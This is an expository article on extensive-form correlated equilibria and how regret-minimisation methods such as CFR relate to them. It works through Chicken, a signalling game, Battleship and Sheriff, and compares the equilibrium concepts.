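# Computing extensive-form correlated equilibria with regret minimisation and related iterative methods

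## What is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium?

An extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) is a solution concept for games with several moves, in which players may hold private information. Before the game begins, a mediator draws a complete plan of play at random. The mediator then privately advises each player on one move at a time, as the game reaches that player's decisions. Players are free to ignore the advice, but in equilibrium no player can expect to earn more by disobeying while everyone else obeys.

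Von Stengel and Forges (2008) introduced the concept in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*. It extends the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974 for games in which each player makes a single choice. Computer scientists took up the sequential version because a fast algorithm can always find one. Nobody knows such an algorithm for Nash equilibria or for the most direct extension of Aumann's idea to sequential games.

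### Game trees and strategies

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree. Each inner node belongs to a player or to chance (such as a shuffled deck), each branch leaving it is an action, and each leaf gives every player a payoff. To model hidden information, the game groups nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart into an information set, and the player makes one decision for the whole set. In poker, for example, two positions that differ only in the opponent's cards lie in the same information set.

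The theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what they knew or did earlier. Formally, the paths from the root to any two nodes in a player's information set contain the same sequence of that player's decision points and actions.

A pure strategy fixes one action at every information set, and pure strategies multiply quickly. A player with ten decision points and two actions at each has 1,024 of them. Solvers therefore use the sequence form, which stores one number x(I,a) for each information set I and action a. The number is the product of the player's own probabilities of playing to I and then choosing a, leaving out chance and the opponents. The player with 1,024 pure strategies needs only 20 such numbers, plus a 1 for the empty sequence at the start. The numbers have to be nonnegative and consistent:

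Σₐ x(I,a) = x(the player's last move before I)

where the right-hand side is 1 if the player has not moved yet. Take a poker player who bets half the time and, after a raise, calls with probability 0.4. "Bet, then call" gets the number 0.2 and "bet, then fold" gets 0.3, and the two add up to the 0.5 for the bet.

Storing products makes a player's expected earnings a linear function of x when the opponents' strategies are fixed. The earnings are a polynomial in the local probabilities, because the term for each leaf is a product of several of them. Linear programs and most of the iterative methods in this field rely on the linearity in x.

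In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, and the players randomise independently. A mediator lets them correlate their choices.

### Aumann's correlated equilibrium, on the game of Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other. Each can chicken out (C) or dare (D), and the table gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | C | D |
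|---|---|---|
| C | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| D | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, and the payoffs are (7, 2) or (2, 7). In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and earns 4⅔ on average. This randomness is wasteful because both drivers dare in one play out of nine and get nothing.

Suppose a mediator picks (C, C) with probability 1/2, picks (C, D) and (D, C) with probability 1/4 each, and never picks (D, D). The mediator tells each driver only their own move. A row player who hears D knows that the other driver heard C, so daring earns 7 and yielding earns 6. If the row player hears C, the other driver heard C with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3, so obeying earns 6·⅔ + 2·⅓ = 4⅔, and daring earns 7·⅔ + 0·⅓ = 4⅔. The game is symmetric, so neither driver can gain by disobeying, and the distribution is a correlated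 equilibrium. Each driver's expected payoff is 6·½ + 2·¼ + 7·¼ = 5.25, more than the 4⅔ of the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

The tie after hearing C results from maximising the drivers' joint payoff. Suppose the mediator puts probability p on each of the two unequal outcomes and 1 − 2p on (C, C). A driver who hears C obeys only if 6(1 − 2p) + 2p is at least 7(1 − 2p), which means p ≥ 1/4. The joint payoff is 12 − 6p, so the mediator does best with p = 1/4, where the two sides are equal. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, give the formula for the best equilibrium in every game of this shape, and it also gives 1/4 here.

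In his own treatment of Chicken, Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used the distribution that puts 1/3 on each of the three outcomes. It pays 5 to each driver, already more than any mixture of the Nash equilibria can give both at once. He also wrote down the general condition. Let p(j,k) be the probability that the mediator recommends j to the row player and k to the column player, and let u be the row player's payoff. Then for every recommended action j and every alternative q,

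Σₖ p(j,k)·[u(j,k) − u(q,k)] ≥ 0

and likewise for the column player. These inequalities are linear in p. The set of correlated equilibria is therefore a convex polyhedron, and finding the best one in a game given as a payoff table is a linear program. Nash equilibria have no such structure, because there p has to be a product of independent probabilities.

Aumann also proved that if players share a common prior and each maximises expected payoff given what they know, the distribution of their play is a correlated equilibrium, with or without a mediator. In one-shot games, the mediator can therefore be hypothetical. Experimental subjects also tend to take advice from a real mediator. In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich (2010), which Forges and Ray review, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that came from a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. It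 is harder to establish why people ignore advice, since a subject may distrust the other player or get the conditional odds wrong.

### Advice one move at a time

The obvious way to apply Aumann's idea to a game tree is to treat each pure strategy as a single action. Before play starts, the mediator draws a pure strategy for every player and tells each player their whole strategy. This is the normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE). One drawback is that players learn a lot before they have to act, and can use that information to find profitable deviations. Another is that the number of obedience conditions is very large. A player with ten two-way decisions has 1,024 possible recommendations and 1,023 alternatives to each, which makes over a million inequalities.

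In an EFCE the mediator still draws the whole joint plan in advance but reveals it one recommendation at a time. Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, describe this as a stack of sealed envelopes, one for each information set, which a player may open only on reaching that set. A player who disobeys gets no further recommendations, while the others continue to receive theirs. This can happen without the mediator punishing anyone, because a plan needs no entry for decision points that the plan itself rules out. Under perfect recall, a player who has left the plan reaches only decision points of that kind, so the envelopes there are empty.

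The deviations to rule out are trigger deviations, each defined by one information set I and one action a available there. The player obeys the mediator until it recommends a at I, then plays a strategy of their own, starting with the move at I. Considering one trigger at a time is enough, because a player who plans to disobey several recommendations will, in any single play of the game, start disobeying at the first of them to occur. The total gain is therefore a sum of gains from single triggers, so if no single trigger is profitable, no combination is.

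The incentive condition compares two sums over leaves. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, state it as follows. For every player i, information set I, action a and continuation strategy from I onwards,

Σ q(z)·uᵢ(z) ≥ Σ p(z)·uᵢ(z)

The left-hand sum runs over the leaves z that come after action a at I, and the right-hand sum over all leaves that come after I. Here uᵢ(z) is player i's payoff at the leaf, and q(z) is the probability that the game ends at z when everybody obeys. The remaining quantity, p(z), is the probability that the trigger goes off and the game then ends at z. It is a product of three factors:

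- the probability of the chance moves on the way to z;
- the probability that the mediator's plan leads player i to I, recommends a there, and has all the other players play towards z;
- the probability that player i's own continuation strategy makes the moves from I to z.

The correlation enters through the middle factor. After hearing a, the player knows something about what the others have been advised to do, and chooses the continuation using only that information.

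The EFCE gap is the largest amount by which any such inequality fails, over all players, triggers and continuations. A plan is an exact EFCE if its gap is zero or less, and an ε-EFCE if its gap is at most ε. Both sides of the inequality include the probability of reaching I, so even when the gap is small, a player may have a strong incentive to disobey at a decision point that the game seldom reaches.

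Measuring the gap takes less computation than checking the NFCE conditions. The player with ten two-way decisions has 20 triggers. The right-hand side is linear in the continuation strategy, so some pure continuation is always optimal, and a single pass up the tree from the leaves finds it.

### The signalling game of von Stengel and Forges

An example from von Stengel and Forges shows the purpose of the envelopes. Chance makes the sender a good or bad type with equal probability. The sender knows the type and sends signal X or Y. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and answers l or r. The payoffs don't depend on the signal. The sender could be a job applicant, and the receiver an employer who hires (l) or rejects (r) the applicant. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

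| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| Good type | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| Bad type | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Both types want the receiver to play l, but the receiver prefers l only against the good type. When the two types are equally likely, the receiver prefers r, which has an expected payoff of 6, compared with 5 for l.

The mediator flips two independent fair coins, one to choose the signal it recommends to the good type and one to choose the signal it recommends to the bad type. It recommends that the receiver play l after the good type's signal and r after the other signal. A good sender opens its envelope, sends the recommended signal and always gets l. A bad sender opens a different envelope, which contains no information about the good type's signal, so it matches that signal half the time.

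There are eight triggers, two actions at each of four information sets. Swapping X and Y turns half of them into the other half, so only four need checking.

- A good sender who hears X gets 4 by obeying, and would get 0 by sending Y.
- A bad sender who hears X gets l with probability 1/2, worth 3, and Y offers exactly the same odds.
- A receiver who sees X and hears l believes the sender is good with probability 2/3, because good senders always use this signal and bad ones use it half the time. Obeying is worth 6⅔ against 6 for r.
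- A receiver who sees X and hears r knows that the sender is bad, and gets 6 by obeying against 0.

The plan is an EFCE. The payoffs are (4, 10) for the good type and (3, 3) on average for the bad type, which gives expected payoffs of (3.5, 6.5) for the whole game.

If the sender saw the full strategy in advance, this would no longer work. A bad sender would copy the signal meant for the good type and get a payoff of 6. The receiver would then face even odds about the sender's type after that signal, and would do better to answer r.

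Every NFCE of this game, and so every Nash equilibrium, gives the sender 0 and the receiver 6. Both sender types want l, so whichever full strategy the sender is recommended, each type must send a signal that is at least as likely to draw l as the other signal. The two types therefore get l with the same probability under every recommendation, and so with the same overall probability, t. The receiver's expected payoff is then 5t + 6(1 − t) = 6 − t. The receiver can guarantee 6 by always answering r, so t must be zero. Withholding the recommendation for the type the sender does not have raises the sender's payoff by 3.5 and the receiver's by 0.5.

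The game also illustrates the EFCE gap. Suppose that the mediator drops the coins and always recommends X to the good type and Y to the bad type, with l after X and r after Y. Obedient play would now give payoffs (2, 8), which suits the receiver better. But a bad sender can switch to X and raise its payoff from 0 to 6, and a bad type comes up half the time, so the EFCE gap is 3. The equilibrium keeps the bad sender obedient by letting it sometimes guess the good type's signal, which lowers the receiver's payoff.

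This depends on the envelope opening only for the right type. If the mediator had to ask the sender which type chance had drawn, a bad sender would claim to be good and receive the winning signal. A separate concept, the communication equilibrium, covers mediators who rely on players' reports, and it adds honest reporting as a condition. An EFCE mediator needs no reports but must tie each piece of advice to the true information set, for which Farina and colleagues point to cryptographic envelopes. This is easy in a computer simulation, where the program knows the state of the game, but elsewhere it is a real assumption. Forges herself, in the 2024 review with Ray, writes that the concept "still lacks firm foundations" of the sort Aumann supplied for one-shot games, though she grants that it has remarkable properties for computation and learning.

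### The chain of equilibrium concepts

The signalling game depends on what a player knows when deciding whether to follow a recommendation, and the other main concepts differ on the same point. In a coarse equilibrium, a player must decide whether to follow a recommendation before seeing it. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, applied this idea to recommendations that arrive one move at a time and called the result the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE). In the older normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), players decide once for the whole game, before play starts.

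| Concept | When the player decides whether to obey | What the player has seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| NFCE | Before play starts | Their whole recommended strategy |
| EFCE | At each information set | The move recommended there, and earlier ones |
| EFCCE | At each information set | Earlier recommended moves only |
| NFCCE | Before play starts | No recommendation at all |

Each set of equilibria contains the one above it:

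Nash ⊂ NFCE ⊂ EFCE ⊂ EFCCE ⊂ NFCCE

A player who knows their whole recommended strategy can carry out any trigger deviation, so a plan that satisfies the NFCE conditions also satisfies the EFCE conditions. Summing the trigger inequalities over all the actions that the mediator might recommend at I gives the EFCCE condition for a player who deviates at I before seeing the recommendation there. Summing the EFCCE conditions over the information sets where a player may make their first move gives the NFCCE condition. The best social welfare (the sum of the players' payoffs) therefore never decreases from the top of the table to the bottom.

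*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses as a counterexample a game in which players would follow a plan before seeing their advice but not after. Two players each choose among three actions without seeing the other's choice. The action d ends the game with 2 for each. If both pick s or both pick w, they get nothing, and if one picks s and the other w, they get 5 and 1 respectively. A mediator who picks (s, w) or (w, s) by a fair coin gives each player 3 on average. Before hearing the advice, neither player can gain by deviating alone, since d gives 2, s gives 2.5 and w gives 0.5 on average, so the plan is a coarse equilibrium. But a player who is told to play w gets 1 by obeying and 2 by switching to d, so the plan is not an EFCE.

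Coarse equilibrium concepts allow more equilibria than EFCE, but they require players to commit to following a recommendation before seeing it, which they may then regret. In an EFCE, players see each recommendation before deciding whether to follow it.

The agent-form correlated equilibrium falls outside the chain. It treats each decision point as a separate agent who can change only that one move, and recommendations continue after a deviation. Every EFCE is an agent-form correlated equilibrium, but the agent form relaxes the EFCE in a different way from the coarse concepts. For example, the game with d, s and w has an NFCCE that is not an agent-form correlated equilibrium. When each player has only one information set, the EFCE, the agent-form correlated equilibrium and the NFCE all reduce to Aumann's original correlated equilibrium, as *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving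 Correlated Equilibria* (2022) notes.

### Two tasks: some equilibrium, or the best one

Most games have many EFCEs, and their payoffs can be far apart. In the signalling game, the plan in which the receiver always answers r is an EFCE with payoffs (0, 6), and the coin-flipping plan is an EFCE with payoffs (3.5, 6.5). An algorithm guaranteed to find an EFCE may return either.

An EFCE always exists, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is an EFCE. In 2008, Huang and von Stengel showed how to compute one in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the game) for games with any number of players, including games with chance moves. Their method adapts a general algorithm called "Ellipsoid Against Hope". Farina and colleagues report that the method does not scale beyond extremely small games, so there was still a need for iterative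 methods, many of which use players who learn from their regrets.

Whether an NFCE can be computed in polynomial time is an open question, even in theory. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that the problem is in PPAD, the complexity class whose hardest problems include finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player payoff table. This limits how hard the problem can be but does not give a polynomial-time algorithm.

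The other task is finding an optimal EFCE, which maximises a linear objective chosen by the mediator, usually social welfare. Complexity theorists study the yes-or-no version of this problem, which is whether some EFCE has welfare above a given threshold. For two players and no chance moves, von Stengel and Forges showed that a polynomial number of linear constraints describes the whole set of EFCEs, so a linear program can find the best one. With chance moves or a third player, the problem becomes NP-hard. The signalling game starts with a single coin toss by chance, so von Stengel and Forges's result does not cover it.

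## What can a mediator achieve that independent players cannot?

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives each player the same expected payoff, so finding one is enough. In other games, payoffs can differ between equilibria, as the signalling game showed. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for looking for the best equilibrium. Doing so avoids equilibria that are worse for everybody than another equilibrium. If players always expect the equilibrium with the highest welfare, they are also less likely to follow different equilibria from one another. And an analyst with no control over the game can learn the range of possible outcomes by maximising one player's payoff and then another's.

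To study how much the choice of equilibrium matters, Farina and colleagues designed two benchmark games, based on Battleship and the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. Both have two players and no chance moves, so a linear program can find the best EFCE. The choice can matter a lot. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2022) found that in their instances of both games, all Nash equilibria give the same payoffs, and no EFCE gives worse ones. An algorithm that guarantees only some EFCE may return one with these payoffs.

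### Battleship

Each player secretly places ships on their own grid. The players then take turns firing at a cell of the other's grid, starting with Player 1, and learn after each shot whether it hit. The game ends when one player has lost every ship or when both have used up their shots. A player's payoff is the value of the ships they sank, minus a loss multiplier of at least 1 times the value of the ships they lost.

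In the instance that Farina and colleagues analyse, the grid has three cells in a row. Each player has two shots and one single-cell ship of value 1, and the loss multiplier is 2. When a ship is sunk, one player gains 1 and the other loses 2, so social welfare falls by 1. Social welfare is therefore highest when both players miss every shot.

In the best Nash equilibrium, both players place their ships and fire at random, never firing at the same cell twice. The table compares each shot's chance of hitting, if the game gets that far, in this equilibrium and in a welfare-maximising EFCE.

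| Shot | Best Nash equilibrium | Best EFCE |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, first | 1/3 | 2/27 |
| Player 2, first | 1/3 | 0 |
| Player 1, second | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Player 2, second | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The probability that both ships survive is the product of the chances of missing. It is 1/9 in the Nash equilibrium and 5/18 in the EFCE, so social welfare rises from −8/9 to −13/18.

The mediator starts by recommending a random position to each player, independently of the other. It then mostly recommends shots that it knows will miss, so a player told to fire at cell 2 can infer that the opponent's ship is probably somewhere else. Players still obey because, if one of them fires at a cell other than the recommended one and misses, the mediator can recommend that the opponent fire at the cell where it told the deviator to place their ship.

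The mediator always advises Player 2 to fire the first shot at an empty cell, so Player 2 knows that Player 1's ship is in one of the other two, with equal probability. Firing at one of those instead is worth −1/2 on average. Half the time the shot hits and Player 2 wins 1. The other half it misses, and Player 1 then learns where Player 2's ship is and sinks it, so Player 2 loses 2. Obeying is also worth −1/2, because Player 1 sinks Player 2's ship with probability 2/5, and otherwise Player 2's last shot hits half the time, which gives −2·(2/5) + (3/5)·(1/2) = −1/2. On Player 1's second shot, obeying and disobeying are both worth −1/5. As in Chicken, the mediator has moved the players as far towards the common good as their incentives allow.

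No punishment can follow Player 2's last shot, so the mediator can't persuade Player 2 to miss it on purpose. The mediator can only hide the ship's location, which leaves a hit probability of 1/2.

Punishing Player 1's first shot is harder. If an unexpected miss always led Player 2 to fire at the position recommended for Player 1's ship, Player 1 could ignore the advice from the start, place the ship elsewhere and fire at random. This would earn Player 1 an average of 1/18, compared with −1/9 for obeying. The mediator therefore has to randomise Player 2's response.

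Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) point out in *Power of Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* that "punishment" is a loose term, because the mediator doesn't watch the game or react to it. Player 2's plan already contains a move for every cell that Player 1 might fire at. If Player 1 fires at the recommended cell, Player 2 opens an envelope that says to miss. If Player 1 fires at another cell, Player 2 opens a different envelope, without knowing that anyone has deviated.

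Only Player 2 gains in this EFCE. Its payoff rises from −7/9 to −11/18, while Player 1's stays at −1/9. As the loss multiplier grows, the best Nash equilibrium stays the same, but ships are sunk less often in the EFCE. The probability that both ships survive approaches 1/3, as does each player's probability of sinking the other's ship, which removes Player 1's advantage from moving first.

### Sheriff

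A Smuggler secretly loads between zero and n_max illegal items. The Smuggler and the Sheriff then bargain for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the Smuggler offers a bribe, up to a maximum, and the Sheriff says yes or no. Only the last round counts:

- If the Sheriff accepts the bribe b, the Smuggler gets v·n − b and the Sheriff gets b, where n is the number of items and v is the value of each one.
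- If the Sheriff inspects and finds n items, the Smuggler pays a fine of p·n to the Sheriff.
- If the Sheriff inspects an empty cargo, the Sheriff pays the Smuggler compensation of s.

An inspection only moves money between the players, so welfare comes entirely from goods that get through. (The main text of the 2019 paper that introduced the game misprints the Smuggler's payoff after an accepted bribe as p·n − b, but the appendix has the right formula.)

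The examples below use v = 5, p = 1, s = 1 and a maximum bribe of 2. Without a mediator, bribery helps little. With a cargo limit of 10, for example, in one Nash equilibrium the Smuggler travels empty with probability 10/11, loads 10 items otherwise, and never offers a bribe. The Sheriff inspects with probability 50/61. The Smuggler's average payoff is 50/61, or about 0.820, mostly from false accusations, and the Sheriff's is 0. Zhang and Sandholm computed the same total welfare, 0.820, for every Nash equilibrium of this game.

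The next table shows the payoffs of the Smuggler and the Sheriff in the best EFCE.

| Bargaining | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | (3, 2) | (8, 2) | (2.28, 1.26) | (1.76, 0.93) | (1.59, 0.77) |
| 2 rounds | (3, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (7.26, 1.82) | (6.65, 1.66) |
| 3 rounds | (3, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |

The payoffs never exceed (8, 2), whatever the limit. The Sheriff earns n by inspecting n items, so a Sheriff who accepts a bribe of 2 must expect at most two items on average, as long as nobody pays a bribe for an empty cargo. Two items are worth 10 in total, or 8 after the bribe.

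With one round, raising the item limit from 2 to 5 hurts both players, even though the Smuggler doesn't have to load more than two. If the mediator advises the Smuggler to load two items and offer a bribe of 2, the Smuggler can load five and offer the same bribe, so the Sheriff has to inspect more often to guard against this.

A second round of bargaining helps because the first bribe has no effect on the payoffs, so the mediator can use it as a passcode. The mediator picks the code in advance, and the Smuggler sees it only after loading the recommended cargo. A Smuggler who loads anything else has to guess the code. If the first bribe is wrong, the mediator advises the Sheriff to inspect, whatever the Smuggler offers later.

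Farina and colleagues show the full plan for a cargo limit of 3. The mediator recommends one item or three with equal probability, and the code is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The Smuggler gives the code, then offers a bribe of 2, which the Sheriff accepts. A Smuggler advised to load one item earns 5 − 2 = 3 by obeying. Loading three items and guessing the code earns 13 with probability 3/8 and loses 3 otherwise, which also averages 3. With only one round, the same bribe has to serve as both code and payment. The best plan then gives expected payoffs of (3.89, 1.43) instead of (8, 2), and the Sheriff inspects in 29 plays out of 79.

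There are 3 possible codes with two rounds and 9 with three, which explains the column for a limit of 10. A Smuggler advised to load two items earns 8 by obeying. With three equally likely codes, loading ten and guessing the code would earn 48/3 − 20/3 = 9⅓, so the mediator can't reach (8, 2). With nine codes, the same gamble would lose about 3.6 on average.

In the game with a limit of 10 and two rounds, Farina and colleagues found that raising the compensation for false alarms from 10 to 100 surprisingly increases the Sheriff's payoff. They suggest that the Smuggler becomes willing to carry more and therefore to pay more in bribes. Raising the fine per item helps the Sheriff at first, but above a fine of about 2.5 the Sheriff earns nothing. The results did not change when Farina and colleagues slightly perturbed the objective, so an arbitrary choice among several optimal equilibria is unlikely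 to explain them.

### How payoffs differ between equilibrium concepts

The mediator can achieve more under the coarse concepts. The table gives the best welfare under each one. The Battleship game uses a two-by-two grid, and each player has two shots. The Sheriff games have a cargo limit of 10.

| Game | Nash | EFCE | EFCCE | NFCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | −0.750 | −0.525 | −0.525 | 0 |
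| Sheriff, 2 rounds | 0.820 | 9.078 | 9.565 | 13.636 |
| Sheriff, 3 rounds | 0.820 | 10 | 10 | 13.636 |

Players in an NFCCE commit before the game starts, so Player 2 in Battleship will miss even with the last shot, and no ship ever sinks. In Sheriff, the mediator can recommend ten items with probability 3/11 and an empty cargo otherwise, always followed by a passcode and a bribe of 2. Inspecting would earn the Sheriff 10·(3/11) − 8/11 = 2 on average, the same as the bribe. Before play starts, the Smuggler's expected payoff is about 11.6, so committing is worthwhile. But a Smuggler with an empty cargo gets nothing in return for the bribe, and under an EFCE or EFCCE would stop obeying before paying it.

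In their work on coarse correlation, Farina and colleagues also computed the full set of payoff pairs that each concept allows. The sets are nested, like the concepts themselves, but how much they grow from one to the next depends on the game. In one Sheriff game, all three sets differ. In Battleship on a two-cell grid, the EFCE and EFCCE sets coincide, and the NFCCE set is larger. In three-card Goofspiel, where two players bid cards for prizes and nobody wins a prize if the bids tie, the EFCCE and NFCCE sets coincide, and the EFCE set is smaller.

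Even so, the best welfare in Goofspiel is the same under all three concepts. With three cards it is 6, the total value of the prizes, so the mediator prevents ties altogether. In most of the games tested, the best EFCCE has the same welfare as the best EFCE, and it takes less time to compute. Someone who cares only about total welfare may therefore lose little accuracy by using EFCCE, though it may divide that welfare differently between the players.

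### Assumptions about the mediator

These games are tiny. Sheriff with a limit of 10 and two rounds has 396 leaves, and Battleship on the two-by-two grid has 1,072. They show that a mediator can greatly improve on independent play in some games, but not how often this happens or how large the gain would be in games with chance moves or more players.

The mediator must also be able to commit to its plan. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires each player's strategy to be a best reply, but not the mediator's. Carrying out a threat lowers welfare, since revealing a ship's position leads to a sinking and an inspection stops goods that would have been worth 5 each. A mediator who cared about welfare and could change the plan during the game would therefore not want to punish deviators, and players who expected this would have no reason to obey.

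Finally, as in the signalling game, the envelopes must open only at the true information set. The passcode in Sheriff works only if a Smuggler with the wrong cargo can't get it, so something other than the Smuggler's word must establish what the cargo is. Zhang and Sandholm computed the best equilibria without this check, called communication equilibria, in which the mediator can pass information between players but learns only what they report. In their Battleship and Sheriff games, the best welfare fell to −0.750 and 0.820, no better than without a mediator.

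Zhang and Sandholm also question whether an EFCE suits applications such as bargaining through an online marketplace. An EFCE mediator advises each player using only that player's own history, and ignores what it could learn from the others. Zhang and Sandholm argue that a rational mediator would use this information, and that communication or certification equilibria often describe such situations better. In a certification equilibrium, players can prove some of what they know.

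## What does ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation find?

The best plans for Battleship and Sheriff came from solving for the mediator's whole plan at once. The standard algorithms for large games with hidden information instead have the players play the game repeatedly, shifting after each round towards choices that would have earned them more. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, does this efficiently in a game tree.

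The players learn without a mediator, but the record of their play can serve as a mediator's plan afterwards. In two-player zero-sum games, CFR leads to a Nash equilibrium. In other games, CFR in general guarantees only the weakest concept in the chain, the NFCCE.

### External regret and regret matching

External regret measures how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. After T rounds it is

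Rᵀ = maxₓ Σₜ u(x, yᵗ) − Σₜ u(xᵗ, yᵗ)

where xᵗ is the player's strategy in round t, yᵗ stands for the strategies of everybody else, and x ranges over all fixed strategies. A regret minimiser is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, whatever the others do, so that the average regret Rᵀ/T falls towards zero.

CFR usually uses regret matching as its regret minimiser. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the player's actual strategy. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

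The table follows one driver in Chicken. Both drivers use regret matching and start from 50:50, so they always have the same probabilities.

| Round | Probability of C | C would pay | D would pay | Driver earns | Total for C | Total for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 2.06 | 1.19 | 0.44 |

After round 2, for example, the totals are 0.25 and 0.75, so the driver yields with probability 1/4 in round 3. After round 3, the totals are 1.19 and 0.44, so the probability of yielding rises to about 0.73.

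The totals stay small because the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. The player's payoff in a round is the average of the actions' payoffs under these probabilities, so the new regrets average to zero under them. If we multiply each positive total by the new regret for that action, the products therefore add up to zero. In round 3, the products are 0.25·0.9375 and 0.75·(−0.3125), which cancel.

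When the cross terms vanish, the sum of the squared positive totals grows each round by at most the sum of the squared new regrets. With |A| actions and payoffs in a range of width Δ, this increase is at most |A|Δ². After T rounds, no total can exceed Δ√(|A|T). The average regret is therefore at most Δ√|A|/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, first proposed regret matching in a form that compares the current action with each alternative. They proved that it leads play to the set of correlated equilibria. CFR uses a form with a weaker guarantee, which compares the player's whole record with always playing one action.

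Regret matching plus resets every negative total to zero after each round. In Chicken, the total for D would be 0 after round 1 instead of −0.25. After round 2 it would be 1, and the driver would yield with probability 1/5 instead of 1/4. An action that has done badly for many rounds can therefore return to play as soon as it starts to do well.

Neither version has a learning rate to tune, and multiplying all the payoffs by a positive constant leaves the strategies unchanged. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues point out in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) that this is especially useful in CFR, where many small learners face payoffs on different scales.

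### CFR step by step

CFR runs a small regret minimiser at each information set, with one regret total per action there. Regret matching could in principle treat each pure strategy in a game tree as an action instead, but it would need a total for each strategy, or 1,024 totals for a player with ten two-way decisions.

Each of these learners needs a payoff for every action, and CFR uses the counterfactual value. For player i, information set I and action a, it is

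v(I,a) = Σ P₋ᵢ(h)·P(ha→z)·uᵢ(z)

The sum runs over the nodes h in I and the leaves z below them. P₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the other players allow the game to reach h, and P(ha→z) is the probability of going from there to z after a, when everybody uses their current strategies. The sum leaves out player i's own probability of playing towards I, so it measures what a would earn if player i had set out to reach I. The learner at I therefore gets useful feedback even when player i currently avoids I.

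One round of CFR then has four steps:

1. At each information set, regret matching turns the totals into probabilities.
2. A pass through the tree computes the counterfactual value of every action.
3. For each action, the algorithm adds to the total the action's value minus the average value under the current probabilities.
4. The algorithm adds the round's strategies to a running average.

In the signalling game of von Stengel and Forges, both players start by choosing each action with probability 1/2. The receiver's response doesn't depend on the signal, so both signals are equally good for each type of sender and the sender's regrets are zero. At the start of the game, the probability that the sender is good and sends X is 1/4, and the same holds for a bad sender. After X, the receiver's counterfactual value is therefore 10/4 = 2.5 for l and 6/4 + 6/4 = 3 for r, and the value of the current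 strategy is their average, 2.75. The cumulative regret rises to 0.25 for r and falls to −0.25 for l. The same happens after Y.

From round 2 onwards, the receiver always answers r. The sender gets 0 whatever it does, so it keeps choosing signals at random. CFR settles on payoffs of (0, 6), although the game has an EFCE with payoffs of (3.5, 6.5).

The reason why small local regrets are enough is that a change of strategy splits into a change at one information set and changes further down. Let R(I) be the largest total at I, and let F(I) be the most a player could have gained by changing strategy at I and everywhere below. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, state the relation between them as

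F(I) ≤ R(I) + maxₐ Σ F(I′)

where the sum covers the player's information sets I′ that can come next after action a. To improve from I onwards, the player picks some a, which gains at most R(I) if play below stays as it was, and then improves the play below, which gains at most the sum. Applying the inequality repeatedly from the start of the game gives the central result about CFR:

Rᵀ ≤ Σ max(R(I), 0)

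The sum covers all of the player's information sets. In the signalling game, the two sides are equal. The receiver would have earned 0.5 more by always answering r, all of it in round 1, and the largest totals at its two information sets are 0.25 each.

Combined with the bound for regret matching, this means that the player's average regret is at most Δ√|A|/√T times the number of their information sets. The bound grows with the number of information sets rather than with the number of pure strategies.

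### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose that after T rounds every player's average regret is at most ε. The average joint play is the uniform mixture of the T strategy profiles. A mediator can implement it by drawing a round t uniformly at random, keeping t secret, and drawing each player's plan from that player's strategy in round t.

If everybody obeys, player i's expected payoff is (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(xᵗ), where xᵗ is now the whole profile in round t. If player i instead decides before the start to ignore the mediator and play a fixed strategy x, the expected payoff is (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(x, x₋ᵢᵗ), because the others still follow their strategies from the round that the mediator drew. Player i gains at most Rᵢᵀ/T ≤ ε by doing this, so the average joint play is an ε-approximate NFCCE.

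The argument works for any number of players and any payoffs. Morrill and colleagues observe that the average regret for any rule that changes a player's strategies equals what the player would gain by applying that rule to the mediator's recommendations. The kinds of rule for which a learning algorithm minimises regret therefore determine which kind of equilibrium it reaches.

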